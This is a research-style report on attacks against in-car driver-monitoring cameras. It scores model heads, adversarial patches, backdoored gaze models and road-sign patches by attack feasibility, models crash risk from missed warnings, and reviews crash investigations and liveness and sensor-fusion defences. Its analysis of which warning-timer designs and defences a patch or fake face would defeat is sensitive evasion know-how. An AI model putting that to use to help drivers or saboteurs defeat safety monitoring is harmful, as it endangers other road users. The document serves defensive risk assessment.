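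Elapsed time is how long the attacker needs to find a weakness and exploit it, and expertise is the skill required. Knowledge of the item reflects how closely the manufacturer guards the necessary information. The window of opportunity covers the type and length of access, and equipment covers the tools. Pickford, Attale and colleagues, in *Systematic Risk Characterisation of Hardware Threats to Automotive Systems*, list the points for each level:

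| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 week 0, up to 1 month 1, up to 6 months 4, up to 3 years 10, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

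More points mean a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 gives a feasibility rating of High, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low, and 25 or more Very low.

Pickford and colleagues apply this method to an attack that copies a Tesla key fob over Bluetooth. They give it 0 points for time, 3 for expertise, 3 for knowledge, 1 for window of opportunity (the car is often parked in a public car park), and 7 for custom-made hardware. The total is 14, which rates as Medium, whereas 13 would have rated as High.

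### Five attacks scored

The scores below are illustrative estimates. They assume that the attacker has to develop the attack, except for the model head, which is already on sale.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a bought model head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | High | Unlimited access, ready-made product |
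| Driver with a computed patch | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 17 | Medium | Expertise |
| Patch on a traffic sign | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Medium | Expertise |
| Insider who plants a backdoor in a gaze model | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 21 | Low | Knowledge |
| Stranger who leaves a patterned object in the cabin | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 27 | Very low | Window of opportunity |

The model head gets 4 points for equipment because Abouelnaga and Jakobs count a tool as specialised if the attacker does not have it but can get it without noticeable effort.

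All three attacks with computed patterns require a substitute model, a printer and many trials, which comes to 17 points before access is counted. Access adds nothing for the driver, 1 point for someone at the roadside and 10 for a stranger to the car. On these estimates, the direction the camera faces matters much less than how easily the attacker can put something in front of it. If the stranger is a valet with regular access, the window of opportunity might rate as moderate, which would lower the total to 21, a Low rating.

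The backdoor attack takes two steps: planting the backdoor and wearing the trigger, a pair of glasses, in the car. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe a rule for such cases from EVITA, a European research project on vehicle security. An attack that requires several steps takes the rating of the least feasible one. If the attacker can choose between alternatives, the most feasible one sets the rating. Wearing glasses is easy, so the backdoor attack keeps the Low rating of the planting step.

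The rule also applies to a driver whose car monitors both eyes and hands, as UN Regulation 171 requires of the Level 2 systems it covers (the original 2024 text is on EUR-Lex). A model head would fool only the eye monitoring, so the driver would still have to hold the wheel or hang a weight on it. Since a weight is as easy to buy as a head, the combined attack stays at High.

The rule can produce odd results when there are alternatives. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing a classifier to read it as 80. A mirror takes no expertise and costs almost nothing, so even with 4 points for having to wait for the sun, the total would be 4, the same as for the model head. Misreading a speed limit would then rate as High overall, although the experiment tested sign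 classification and did not show that the trick works on a production car.

### How much depends on the analyst?

A disagreement about one factor can change the rating, because the Medium band is only six points wide and the Low band five. If the driver with the computed patch needs confidential rather than restricted information about the camera, the total rises from 17 to 21, which is rated Low. If public information and moderate skill are enough, the total falls to 11, which is rated High. Nobody has tested such a patch in a car, so there is little evidence to show which total is right.

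Scores also depend on how elapsed time is defined. EVITA uses the same point values but assigns them to shorter periods, so an attack that takes up to six months gets 10 points instead of 4. Pickford and colleagues describe elapsed time as the time since the attack was published. Taken literally, this would give the 2017 stop-sign stickers 19 points and raise a sign patch's score to 33, even though years of published research should make the attack easier to repeat.

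HEAVENS, another scoring scheme, leaves out time altogether and gives each of the other factors 0 to 3 points. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, propose a way to convert its totals into the standard's four ratings. They compared the two schemes on all 256 combinations of the four shared factors, estimating the missing time score as half the sum of the others. The ratings agreed in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. Applied to the five attacks, the schemes give these results:

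| Attack | ISO/SAE 21434 | With EVITA's time periods | HEAVENS, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought model head | 4, High | 4, High | 1, High |
| Driver's computed patch | 17, Medium | 23, Low | 4, Medium |
| Patch on a traffic sign | 18, Medium | 24, Low | 5, Medium |
| Backdoored gaze model | 21, Low | 27, Very low | 6, Medium |
| Stranger's object | 27, Very low | 33, Very low | 7, Low |

The attacks rank in the same order in all three columns, but four of the five change level. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the levels, though its consistency is limited evidence because all three columns rely on the same guesses about skill and access. Röttgermann and colleagues note that different experts will score the same attack differently, and that a numerical system cannot remove that uncertainty.

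Two choices affect the scores especially strongly, and the first is whether to score the person who develops an attack or the person who uses it. If a seller offered a working patch online, the buyer's score would be 4 points, the same as for the model head. Pickford and colleagues observe something similar about the key fob, whose hardware takes specialist skill to build but much less skill to use.

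The backdoor's rating also depends on how the analyst scores an insider's knowledge. A supplier's employee may already have the confidential information that accounts for 7 of the backdoor's 21 points. If the analyst gives it no points, the backdoor scores 14 and becomes Medium. An outsider who poisons a public image collection would have to guess which collections the supplier uses and might wait years for a model trained on them to reach a car. With 10 points each for time and window of opportunity, the outsider's total would be 33.

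### When the attacker owns the car

The standard also offers a quicker approach, which rates an attack by its vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the target. The more remote the attacker can be, the higher the feasibility rating. This makes some sense for strangers, since a remote intruder can try many cars without being seen near any of them. But it underrates the model head, which gets a low rating because it has to be inside the cabin, even though drivers are already buying it. A remote intruder who fakes the camera's images would get a high rating, although no such attack on a cabin camera is known. The sign patch does not fit the categories well, because the attacker neither touches the car nor uses a network.

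The third approach borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws:

$$E=8.22\times V\times C\times P\times U$$

Here $V$ stands for the attack vector, $C$ for complexity, $P$ for the privileges the attacker needs and $U$ for whether anyone other than the attacker has to act. $V$ is 0.2 for physical access and about four times as much for the most remote attacks, so an attack inside the cabin can't score much more than a quarter of the maximum, however simple it is. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* cites a study that found the three approaches neither equivalent nor interchangeable. It adds that ISO/SAE 21434 does not specify the risk at which a company must act, so two carmakers with identical scores could decide differently.

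Oberti and colleagues argue that the fixed weights suit office computer networks better than vehicles. Their example is reprogramming an engine control unit. The vector approach gives this attack a low rating because it requires physical access, yet industry figures show that it is common. The attacker is usually the owner, who has unlimited time and can reach the diagnostic port from the driver's seat. The same assumption affects how much protection a component gets, because an attack that needs physical access can justify only the lower two of the standard's four cybersecurity assurance levels.

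Oberti and colleagues criticise all three approaches, but their objection applies less to the five-factor score. Under that score, the model head is rated High as long as the analyst treats the owner as an attacker and scores the window of opportunity as unlimited. An analyst who considers only strangers would add 10 points for access and get 14, or Medium, even though any owner can install the head in minutes.

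### Following the money

As one remedy, Oberti and colleagues propose adjusting the weights for owner-approved attacks according to what owners discuss online. Their software searches Twitter for terms such as "dpfdelete", which refers to removing a diesel exhaust filter, and ranks attacks by the number of posts, views and interactions. It does not change the weights for third-party attacks, because thieves and saboteurs rarely post about their attacks on social media.

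The results depend on the period searched. With all posts included, physical reprogramming of the engine unit ranked highest, but recent posts pointed to reprogramming through the diagnostic port. The method might also have missed the model heads at first, because a Twitter search for words about cheating would not find products that sellers call decorations. A widely shared joke, on the other hand, could make a rare trick look common.

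Their second remedy uses market demand and price. It turns the break-even calculation around to find the largest development cost that sales could repay:

$$FC=\frac{N\,(PPIA-VCU)}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of owners who might buy, $PPIA$ the highest price they would pay, $VCU$ the cost of each unit and $n$ the number of competing sellers. For devices that disable the exhaust filter on excavators in Europe, Oberti and colleagues estimate 1,406 potential buyers, a price of €360 and a margin of €310. With three sellers, each could spend about €145,286 on development before losing money. They conclude that the filter's protection should withstand an investment of that size.

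This figure is better understood as a budget, with an attack being commercially feasible if it costs less than that to develop. They also describe it as the investment an attack requires and say that a higher value makes the attack less feasible. That is confusing because the formula doesn't include the attack's difficulty, and having more buyers raises the result while making the attack more attractive.

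Model heads cost very little to develop. According to Carscoops, one Tesla owner in China was making and selling them, and a suction cup holds the head to the windscreen. Even a few buyers could cover the development cost, so competition among sellers matters little. The market approach is therefore consistent with the five-factor score, and it explains why the product exists.

A computed patch has a much weaker market, because most drivers would not pay more for one than a plastic head costs. Carmakers could add checks that reject plastic faces, but drivers would then be willing to pay more for a patch.

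Oberti and colleagues restrict the market approach to attacks that owners want, so it does not apply to the sign patch or the stranger's object, which have no buyers. Those two attacks still need the five-factor score, because a lack of buyers does not make sabotage technically harder.

### Reliability, feedback and persistence

The five factors measure the effort an attack takes, so two patches that require the same effort get the same total even if one works on nine drives in ten and the other on one in ten. In the tests on four production cars, 28 of 30 combinations of pattern and target never worked, but that result does not change the sign patch's 18 points.

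An analyst can partly correct for this by defining success before scoring. If the driver's patch has to work in nine out of ten trials, the elapsed time must include all the work needed to make it that reliable. If that takes two years instead of six months, the total rises from 17 to 23 and the rating falls to Low.

Feedback and persistence also differ between attacks with similar scores:

| Attack | What the attacker learns from each attempt | How long the attack stays usable |
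|---|---|---|
| Bought model head | Warning or silence, within seconds | Until an update rejects fake faces |
| Driver's computed patch | The same | Until an update changes the model |
| Patch on a traffic sign | Little from passing cars, more from a rented one | Until someone cleans or replaces the sign |
| Backdoored gaze model | Full results before release, little afterwards unless the attacker has such a car | Until the supplier replaces the model |
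| Stranger's object | Usually nothing | Until the driver moves it |

The one-point difference between the driver's patch and the sign patch understates the driver's advantage in feedback, because the driver can test each version in the same car and on the same face where it will be used. However, one sign patch can affect thousands of cars, while the driver's patch affects only one.

There is better evidence that a patch can work for a roadside attacker than for a driver, even though the driver has better conditions for developing one. Researchers have hidden a stop sign from a production car with a printed pattern, but nobody has published a comparable result for a cabin camera.

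### One attentive frame or a majority?

How long a deception must last depends on the warning timer. European Commission rules allow the European distraction warning to switch itself off while a Level 2 system with its own driver monitoring is active, so the timer in UN Regulation 171 then matters more to a driver who wants to look away while the car steers. Above 10 km/h, the regulation's original text requires the system to ask the driver to look at the road after at most 5 seconds of looking away. The driver counts as attentive again after looking back for long enough, which is at least 200 milliseconds.

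These times may have changed since then. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025) includes a first series of amendments, in force since September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group sent a second series, with enhanced driver-monitoring provisions, for a vote in June 2026.

Suppose that a camera takes 20 frames a second, so that 5 seconds contain 100 frames. A driver is looking at a phone, and a patch makes the software misread a share $q$ of the frames as attentive. If a single attentive frame resets the timer, the chance of avoiding a warning in those 5 seconds is

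$$1-(1-q)^{100}$$

With $q$ at 10%, this is 99.997%. Even over a minute of looking at the phone, the chance of no warning is about 99.7%.

Now suppose that the system instead warns if more than half of the 100 frames show inattention. The patch has to produce at least 50 attentive frames, and the chance becomes

$$\sum_{k=50}^{100}\binom{100}{k}q^k(1-q)^{100-k}$$

which is practically zero at 10%. The table also includes a timer that resets only after 200 milliseconds of attention, or four attentive frames in a row.

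| Frames misread as attentive | No warning if one frame resets the timer | No warning if four frames in a row reset it | No warning under a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 0.9% | Practically 0% |
| 40% | Over 99.9% | 80% | 2.7% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% |

A patch that works one time in ten is nearly perfect against the first design but useless against the other two. Its 17 points don't reflect this difference. The majority vote is hypothetical, but the 200-millisecond minimum is in the regulation. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away briefly, such as demanding a longer look back or issuing a request immediately. A patch that works in brief bursts would look like this behaviour, so it might fail even when it works for four frames in a row.

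The calculation treats frames as independent, which exaggerates the differences between designs. If a patch either works for an entire glance or not at all, its chance of success is $q$ under every design. A model head is close to this extreme because the camera records the same attentive face in almost every frame, so a stricter timer would do little to stop it.

An attacker can more easily induce a false alarm when the timer is designed to resist intermittent evasion. Suppose an object makes 60% of an attentive driver's frames look inattentive. A timer that resets after one attentive frame would almost never trigger a false warning. The chance of a false warning within 5 seconds is about 20% with the four-frame rule and 97% with a majority vote.

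## How much harm can follow when a cabin camera is deceived?

The immediate effect of evading a cabin camera is that a warning fails to sound. The attack does not steer the car, and on most journeys nothing else happens. A crash also requires an inattentive driver and a driving error that the driver would otherwise have caught. US investigators have documented fatal crashes involving both, but no known official finding attributes a crash to a deliberately deceived cabin camera.

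### From a missing warning to a crash

With Level 2 assistance, the driver has to take over whenever the car does something unsafe or fails to react to a hazard. The number of resulting crashes per kilometre is

$$R=e\,m\,c$$

where $e$ is the number of necessary takeovers per kilometre, $m$ the share that the driver misses and $c$ the share of missed takeovers that end in a crash. Deceiving the driver-monitoring system mainly affects $m$.

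Suppose, for illustration, that a car needs its driver to take over once every 1,000 km, and that an attentive driver misses one in 1,000 of these takeovers while an inattentive driver misses one in five. The attentive driver then misses one takeover every million kilometres, and the inattentive driver misses one every 5,000 km, 200 times as often.

If one missed takeover in 50 ends in a crash, the inattentive driver crashes once in 250,000 km. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year this way would crash about once every 17 years on average. An owner who has used a model head for months without trouble has therefore learned very little about its danger.

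The factor of 200 compares a driver who always pays attention with one who never does. Deceiving the camera usually has a smaller effect, because monitored drivers also look away. If the deception raises a driver's inattention from 10% to 50% of the time, the share of takeovers the driver misses rises about fivefold, from about 2% to 10%. The increase is closer to the full factor of 200 when a driver deceives the camera in order to sleep.

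Even a small number of such drivers could account for a disproportionate share of missed takeovers. If one driver in 1,000 is always inattentive and the rest are always attentive, that one driver accounts for about 17% of all missed takeovers.

### Crashes with inattentive drivers

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes from 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain highways. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered first. Three people died. In both cars, the driver-monitoring system had classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

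Before the crash in San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In one five-second period, the driver looked at the screen for 4 seconds and glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system warned the driver only after 5 continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset the timer. It had already issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

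In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. The system recorded a forward gaze with high confidence, but its single stored image showed a dark object in the driver's hand near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later had a driver of similar height hold a phone in that position in the same model of car. Whenever this driver looked at the phone, the system classified the gaze as directed at the windscreen. The camera, mounted on the steering column, could not detect that the phone was in the driver's line of sight.

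The NTSB describes no tampering in either crash. Ordinary glances and a badly placed phone had the same effect as a successful evasion, so the crashes are good evidence of what can happen when monitoring fails, though they provide no evidence of how often drivers deliberately deceive it.

The drivers' attention mattered because the cars had few other safeguards. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but Ford had designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because false detections could cause sudden braking. Ford also told investigators it would not expect emergency braking systems of that generation to respond reliably in such conditions.

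According to InsideEVs, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and identified patterns in 467 of them. One group consisted of frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA analysed 211 crashes in more detail. Thirteen were fatal, and in total the crashes caused 14 deaths and 49 injuries. In 109 cases, the data showed how long an engaged driver could have seen the hazard. It would have been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of these cases and for more than 10 seconds in 19.

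NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention". Its findings concern the period before a December 2023 recall, when Tesla monitored attention mainly through steering-wheel torque. A deceived camera therefore probably does not explain most of the crashes it examined. Weights on the wheel could have contributed to some, but the totals do not separate drivers who defeated the monitoring from drivers whom it failed to keep attentive.

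Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with an obstructed cabin camera, or with sunglasses or hats that interfere with detection. The videos suggest that drivers can sleep without the car stopping, but they don't show how the drivers avoid the warnings.

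Hill and Parkinson (2026) report further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* and note that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. A report that driver assistance was on does not establish that it caused a crash or that the driver was inattentive. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the driver in one recent case had overridden the system.

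The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that deceived cameras have never contributed to a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on. The cabin module in each car stored one image, taken two seconds before impact. Such an image would probably expose a model head but might not expose a patterned cap.

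### When someone also attacks the view of the road

A road-scene attack works on a different part of the formula. It creates the driving error, which increases $e$, and an attentive driver may still correct it. A deceived cabin camera removes that protection. Suppose that attacks on road signs double the number of takeovers a car needs, from one to two per 1,000 km. With the same assumptions about drivers as before, the number of missed takeovers per million kilometres is:

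| | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| No road-scene attack | 1 | 200 |
| Road-scene attack | 2 | 400 |

The same attack adds one missed takeover for the attentive driver and 200 for the inattentive one. The two attackers do not have to cooperate or know of each other. A vandal who puts up a patterned sign benefits whenever a passing driver has put a model head in front of the cabin camera.

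The table is based on the assumption that drivers catch the errors an attacker causes as easily as ordinary ones, which may not be true. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* tests this with a simulated driver. The target was OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that owners fit to their own cars, which was run in the CARLA simulator. The attacker, who has already broken into the software, adds a faint pattern to the camera's image of the vehicle ahead. This makes the system overestimate the distance, so the car accelerates towards that vehicle. The attack begins only when the car is already close to the vehicle and gaining on it.

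The simulated car travelled at 60 mph and started 75 metres behind another vehicle. In the four scenarios, that vehicle stayed at 35 or 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35, or accelerated from 35 to 50. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each main attack, first without safeguards and then with a driver who could intervene.

This driver reacted to collision warnings, hard braking, unexpected acceleration, excessive speed, a gap of less than about one car length, or an obvious change in the camera image on the car's display. The driver noticed each sign within a hundredth of a second and responded 2.5 seconds later, usually by braking hard.

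| Attack | Collisions without safeguards | With a driver, but emergency braking off or deceived by the same images | With a driver and emergency braking that uses its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |
| Existing optimisation method | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random pattern | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

The driver helped more against cruder attacks. The existing method caused 534 collisions without safeguards and none with them, because its pattern was visible enough to alert the driver every time. Against the new method, the driver and the basic limits on acceleration prevented only 174 of 1,000 collisions. If the driver were asleep, the existing method would therefore go from harmless to working about half the time, but the new method would be only about 1.2 times as successful.

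Replaying recorded video was another attack that worked only if the driver did not intervene in time. When the researchers replaced the live images with a closely matched recording, the car crashed in 95.1% of runs, but a driver who intervened 2.5 seconds after the attack began prevented every crash.

The experiment did not test emergency braking with a sleeping driver, the most relevant case for a deceived cabin camera. Every test of emergency braking also included an awake driver, so we can't tell from the results how many collisions the brakes would have prevented alone. The simulated driver is also unrealistic, because it detects every anomaly within a hundredth of a second, which no person could do, yet doesn't brake until the gap shrinks to one car length, when a real driver might have braked long before.

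The researchers also tried the attack on a real Lexus fitted with OpenPilot. With its speed set to 28 mph, the Lexus approached a dummy car made of plastic pipe and a photograph of a car's rear. It followed the dummy at a safe distance without the attack, but hit it under attack despite emergency braking. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react. A driver looking at a phone would probably have to wait for that warning, unlike one watching the road.

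### What do drivers notice?

The same study asked 30 people to sit in the driver's seat of a parked car and watch recorded motorway scenes on its display. After each scene, they said whether they had noticed anything that would make them take control.

More than 75% of participants noticed the random patterns. For the two faintest versions of the new pattern, nobody wanted to take over after watching the video, and fewer than 20% did after seeing an enlarged still image. In contrast, 80% said they would take over after seeing a picture of a physical attack from earlier research, a large printed patch on the back of a truck.

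These figures probably overstate how often drivers would notice a pattern, because the participants had been asked to look for problems and were not driving. They are also weak evidence of how people respond to a car's movements. Someone who sees nothing wrong on the display may still brake when the car accelerates towards a truck.

If the 80% figure held on the road, one attentive driver in five would ignore the printed patch. Nearly every driver looking at a phone would miss it, so inattention would make the attack about five times as likely to go unchallenged. The factor was 200 in the first example because we assumed an attentive driver much more reliable than these participants.

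### The consequences of a false alarm

An induced alarm has different consequences, because the driver is attentive when it begins. Usually it only annoys the driver, who hears a warning, sees no reason for it and carries on.

Repeated false alarms can do more damage because the driver may learn to ignore the system. If a driver needs one genuine warning a month and a hidden object causes two false ones a day, only about one warning in 61 is genuine. A driver who stops responding to the warnings, or switches them off where the car allows it, loses much of the protection that an evasion attack would remove.

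The car may also withdraw its assistance. An attentive driver can usually keep driving without it, so the main harm is inconvenience. A sudden handover in a bend would be more dangerous, especially if the driver's hands were off the wheel.

The worst outcome is an unnecessary stop in fast traffic. If a BlueCruise driver does not look back at the road, the Ford system gives visual and audible alerts, then a physical one, and then brakes. It slows to 10 km/h if the lane markings are visible and no vehicle is ahead, and stops completely if it cannot see the markings. A car approaching from behind at 110 km/h would close a 100-metre gap to a car moving at 10 km/h in 3.6 seconds. If its driver took 2.5 seconds to react, only about one second would be left to brake.

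An attacker would find this difficult to cause. The attentive driver would probably take over during the earlier alerts, and a single forward gaze of 0.2 seconds resets the Ford timer. The leniency that failed the San Antonio driver therefore protects against induced alarms. No known crash began with an induced alarm. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on freeways before the fatal impacts. The crashes illustrate the danger of such a stop, but the article does not connect either stop with a false alarm.

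A false record may matter more to a commercial driver than the alarm, because the driver's job could depend on that record. The video clip could clear the driver, but only if the employer watches it instead of relying on the software's count of distraction events. Such a classification can take a lot of work to correct. The Philadelphia investigators needed the stored image and a reconstruction in an identical car to establish that a high-confidence reading could be wrong. A driver disputing a routine warning is unlikely to get that much help.

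Evasion can also falsify the record in the driver's favor. After a crash, a deceived system's log might show that a sleeping driver had been watching the road. This could shift blame onto the carmaker or another driver, unless an image or a witness contradicted the log.

### Who bears the harm?

All three people who died in the BlueCruise crashes were outside the Fords. One was in a stationary car, one was getting out of a car and the third was standing beside the vehicles. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries. In such a crash, the seat belt, airbag and front of the car protect the striking driver but not someone standing in the road.

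Other crashes have killed the inattentive driver. A Tesla driver died in a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, after playing a game on a phone, and the NTSB reports that another driver had minor injuries. These few cases cannot show which outcome is more common, partly because the NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate.

People who are not on the road can also be at risk. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla, reportedly using driver assistance, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The report does not suggest that the driver had deceived the cabin camera.

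A driver who uses a model head chooses the risk, and passengers may see the head and object to it, but people in other cars have no way of knowing about it. A driver who considers only their own safety will therefore underestimate the total harm, particularly if a crash is likely to injure someone else more severely than the driver.

Deceiving a cabin camera and attacking the road scene also differ in how many errors drivers fail to correct. On the assumptions used above, a driver who is inattentive for 15,000 km a year would miss three necessary takeovers. If 1,000 drivers bought model heads and behaved the same way, they would miss 3,000 a year. In the earlier patterned-sign example, attentive drivers would miss only about 0.35 of the 350 errors each week.

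## Which defences and rules work against which attackers?

Liveness detection and comparison with other sensors work best against a driver who shows the camera a fake face. They do little against most other attackers, and no single defence stops everyone. The rules for new cars mostly require tests of driver monitoring with a cooperative driver. A UN regulation on Level 2 assistance goes further by requiring manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, but it does not require a test with a fake face.

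| Defence | Attackers it can stop | Attackers it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness detection | Drivers with photographs or model heads; thieves at a face lock | Drivers who wear a patterned cap on their real head; intruders who replay real footage |
| Agreement with other sensors | Drivers who sleep or leave the seat behind a fake face; strangers who induce false alarms | Drivers who read a phone with one hand on the wheel |
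| Lens-block detection | Drivers who cover the lens | Anyone who shows the camera a clear false face |
| Adversarial training | Anyone whose computed pattern resembles those used in training | Drivers with photographs or model heads |
| Authenticated camera link | Intruders who replace images on the network | Anyone who puts an object in view; suppliers who plant a backdoor |

### Is the face alive?

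The simplest liveness check looks for blinks. A plain model head never blinks, but some people blink rarely, so the software has to wait before it treats a face as false. If a driver blinks at random moments, $r$ times a minute on average, the chance of no blink in $t$ minutes is

$$e^{-rt}$$

A 30-second blink check would wrongly flag about one period in 1,800 for someone who blinks 15 times a minute, and one in seven for someone who blinks four times a minute. Extending the check to two minutes reduces the second figure to about one in 3,000, but it also gives a driver behind a model head two minutes before the car reacts. A looping video passes a check of any length.

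Pupils are harder to imitate. The camera's infrared lamps create a small bright reflection on the front of the eye, which moves relative to the pupil as the eye turns but stays fixed in a photograph. A lamp beside the lens also makes the pupil look bright, because the retina reflects light back towards its source, while a lamp farther away leaves the pupil dark. A camera that fires the two lamps in turn can check for this change, which printed eyes do not produce. The check fails if the driver wears sunglasses that block infrared. A mask with eye holes would pass it. This is a problem for a face lock but matters much less for attention monitoring, because the camera could still track where the driver's real eyes point.

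Depth exposes a small head near the lens. A camera with two lenses compares the positions of the same point in both images. The shift in pixels is

$$d=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $Z$ the distance to the face. With a focal length of 800 pixels and lenses 2 centimetres apart, a driver's face 70 centimetres away shifts by about 23 pixels. A model head at 15 centimetres shifts by 107. A flat photograph also lacks the relief of a nose and cheeks. Beards and sunglasses should cause few false alarms here, but the method needs hardware that few cabin cameras have. It would not detect printed glasses on a real head.

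A camera with infrared lamps at both 850 and 940 nanometres could help distinguish skin from many papers and plastics by comparing the two images. Skin reflects slightly less at 940 nanometres because the water in it absorbs more there, while many papers and plastics change less. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) also describes methods that look for the small variations each heartbeat causes in facial skin. Both approaches need bare skin, so a surgical mask, a thick beard or heavy make-up can make a real driver look fake.

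Results from infrared cameras vary widely. The detector that Kotwal and colleagues tested on recordings from a car was far more accurate than the commercial one that George and Marcel tested, which rejected almost 30% of real faces.

### How often do detectors make mistakes?

The best recent measurements come from research on face recognition, which protects identity rather than measuring attention. Manasa and colleagues bought 28 stretchy nylon masks, each printed with a face, from an online seller. Twenty-five people wore them over the face or on the back of the head. The researchers ran five published detectors, none trained on nylon masks, on images of the wearers and of 100 people without masks.

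The table gives the equal error rate, which is the detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of real faces it rejects.

| Detector | Mask over the face | Mask on the back of the head |
|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% |
| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% |

Each figure is an average over four versions of the detector, trained on different image collections. GACD's versions differed so much that its average is a poor guide to any one of them. The best detector for one position was not the best for the other, so a carmaker that chose a detector by testing it on one type of fake could be unprepared for another.

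Even the lowest error rate would cause many false accusations in cars. Suppose that one driver in 1,000 uses a fake face and the car checks each driver once, with an error rate of 1.95%. Among 100,000 drivers, the check would catch 98 of the 100 fakes but wrongly flag about 1,950 honest drivers, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct.

Repeating the check would help with random errors, but if a scar or glasses cause the error, the same driver will probably fail every time and may lose the assistance permanently. Manasa and colleagues asked participants to take off their glasses, and all the people in the unmasked images were Asian, so the results do not show how often the detectors would reject people who wear glasses or people of other backgrounds. The recordings were also one- to two-second phone videos made in an office, whereas a cabin camera runs for hours, usually in infrared.

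Drivers already complain about false alarms. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* reports that reviewers say current systems often mistake ordinary blinking and head movements for drowsiness. A system that also wrongly flagged drivers for faking their faces would give them another reason to switch it off or defeat it.

### Do the face and the rest of the cabin agree?

Software can also check whether a face is in the right place relative to the driver's body. Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) studied T-shirts printed with faces in *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*. In earlier tests, two recognition systems accepted such faces about 99% of the time, and the best of five detectors had an equal error rate of about 12.5%. Ibsen and colleagues instead measured the vertical gap between the top of the detected person and the top of the lowest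 detected face. A face on the chest leaves a large gap, even if the wearer's real face is also visible.

This check separated all 1,608 T-shirt attacks from 152 genuine recordings, but the genuine recordings came from only 19 people, each alone in front of a white wall. In a car, a passenger leaning into view could confuse the check. The check would also miss a model head that covers the driver's face in the image, because it appears where a head should be. A better check for this case would compare the size of the face with that of the shoulders, or test whether the two move together. A camera at the mirror can see the shoulders, but one on the steering column may not.

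A false face does not affect the evidence from seat, belt and steering-wheel sensors. During Level 2 driving, the car steers, so hands on the wheel are better evidence than steering movements. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, requires the driver to be in the seat with the belt fastened before assistance can start. In its original text, the car must also prompt the driver to hold the wheel after at most 5 seconds with hands off. It may wait another 5 seconds if the camera confirms that the driver is looking at the road.

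A model head would gain the driver those extra 5 seconds. If the driver still did not touch the wheel, the car would have to strengthen its request within 10 seconds and begin an emergency stop within another 10. The deception would therefore last no more than 30 seconds, unless the driver also deceived the hand sensor, for example with a weight on a torque-sensing wheel. The original regulation reserves space for later rules on hands-off driving, and a car that allows hands-off driving loses the protection of the hand sensor.

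Designers also have to decide what happens when sensors disagree. Suppose two independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of honest drivers and miss half of the drivers who are evading.

| The car responds if | Honest drivers flagged | Evading drivers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either check fails | 3.96% | 25% |
| Both checks fail | 0.04% | 75% |

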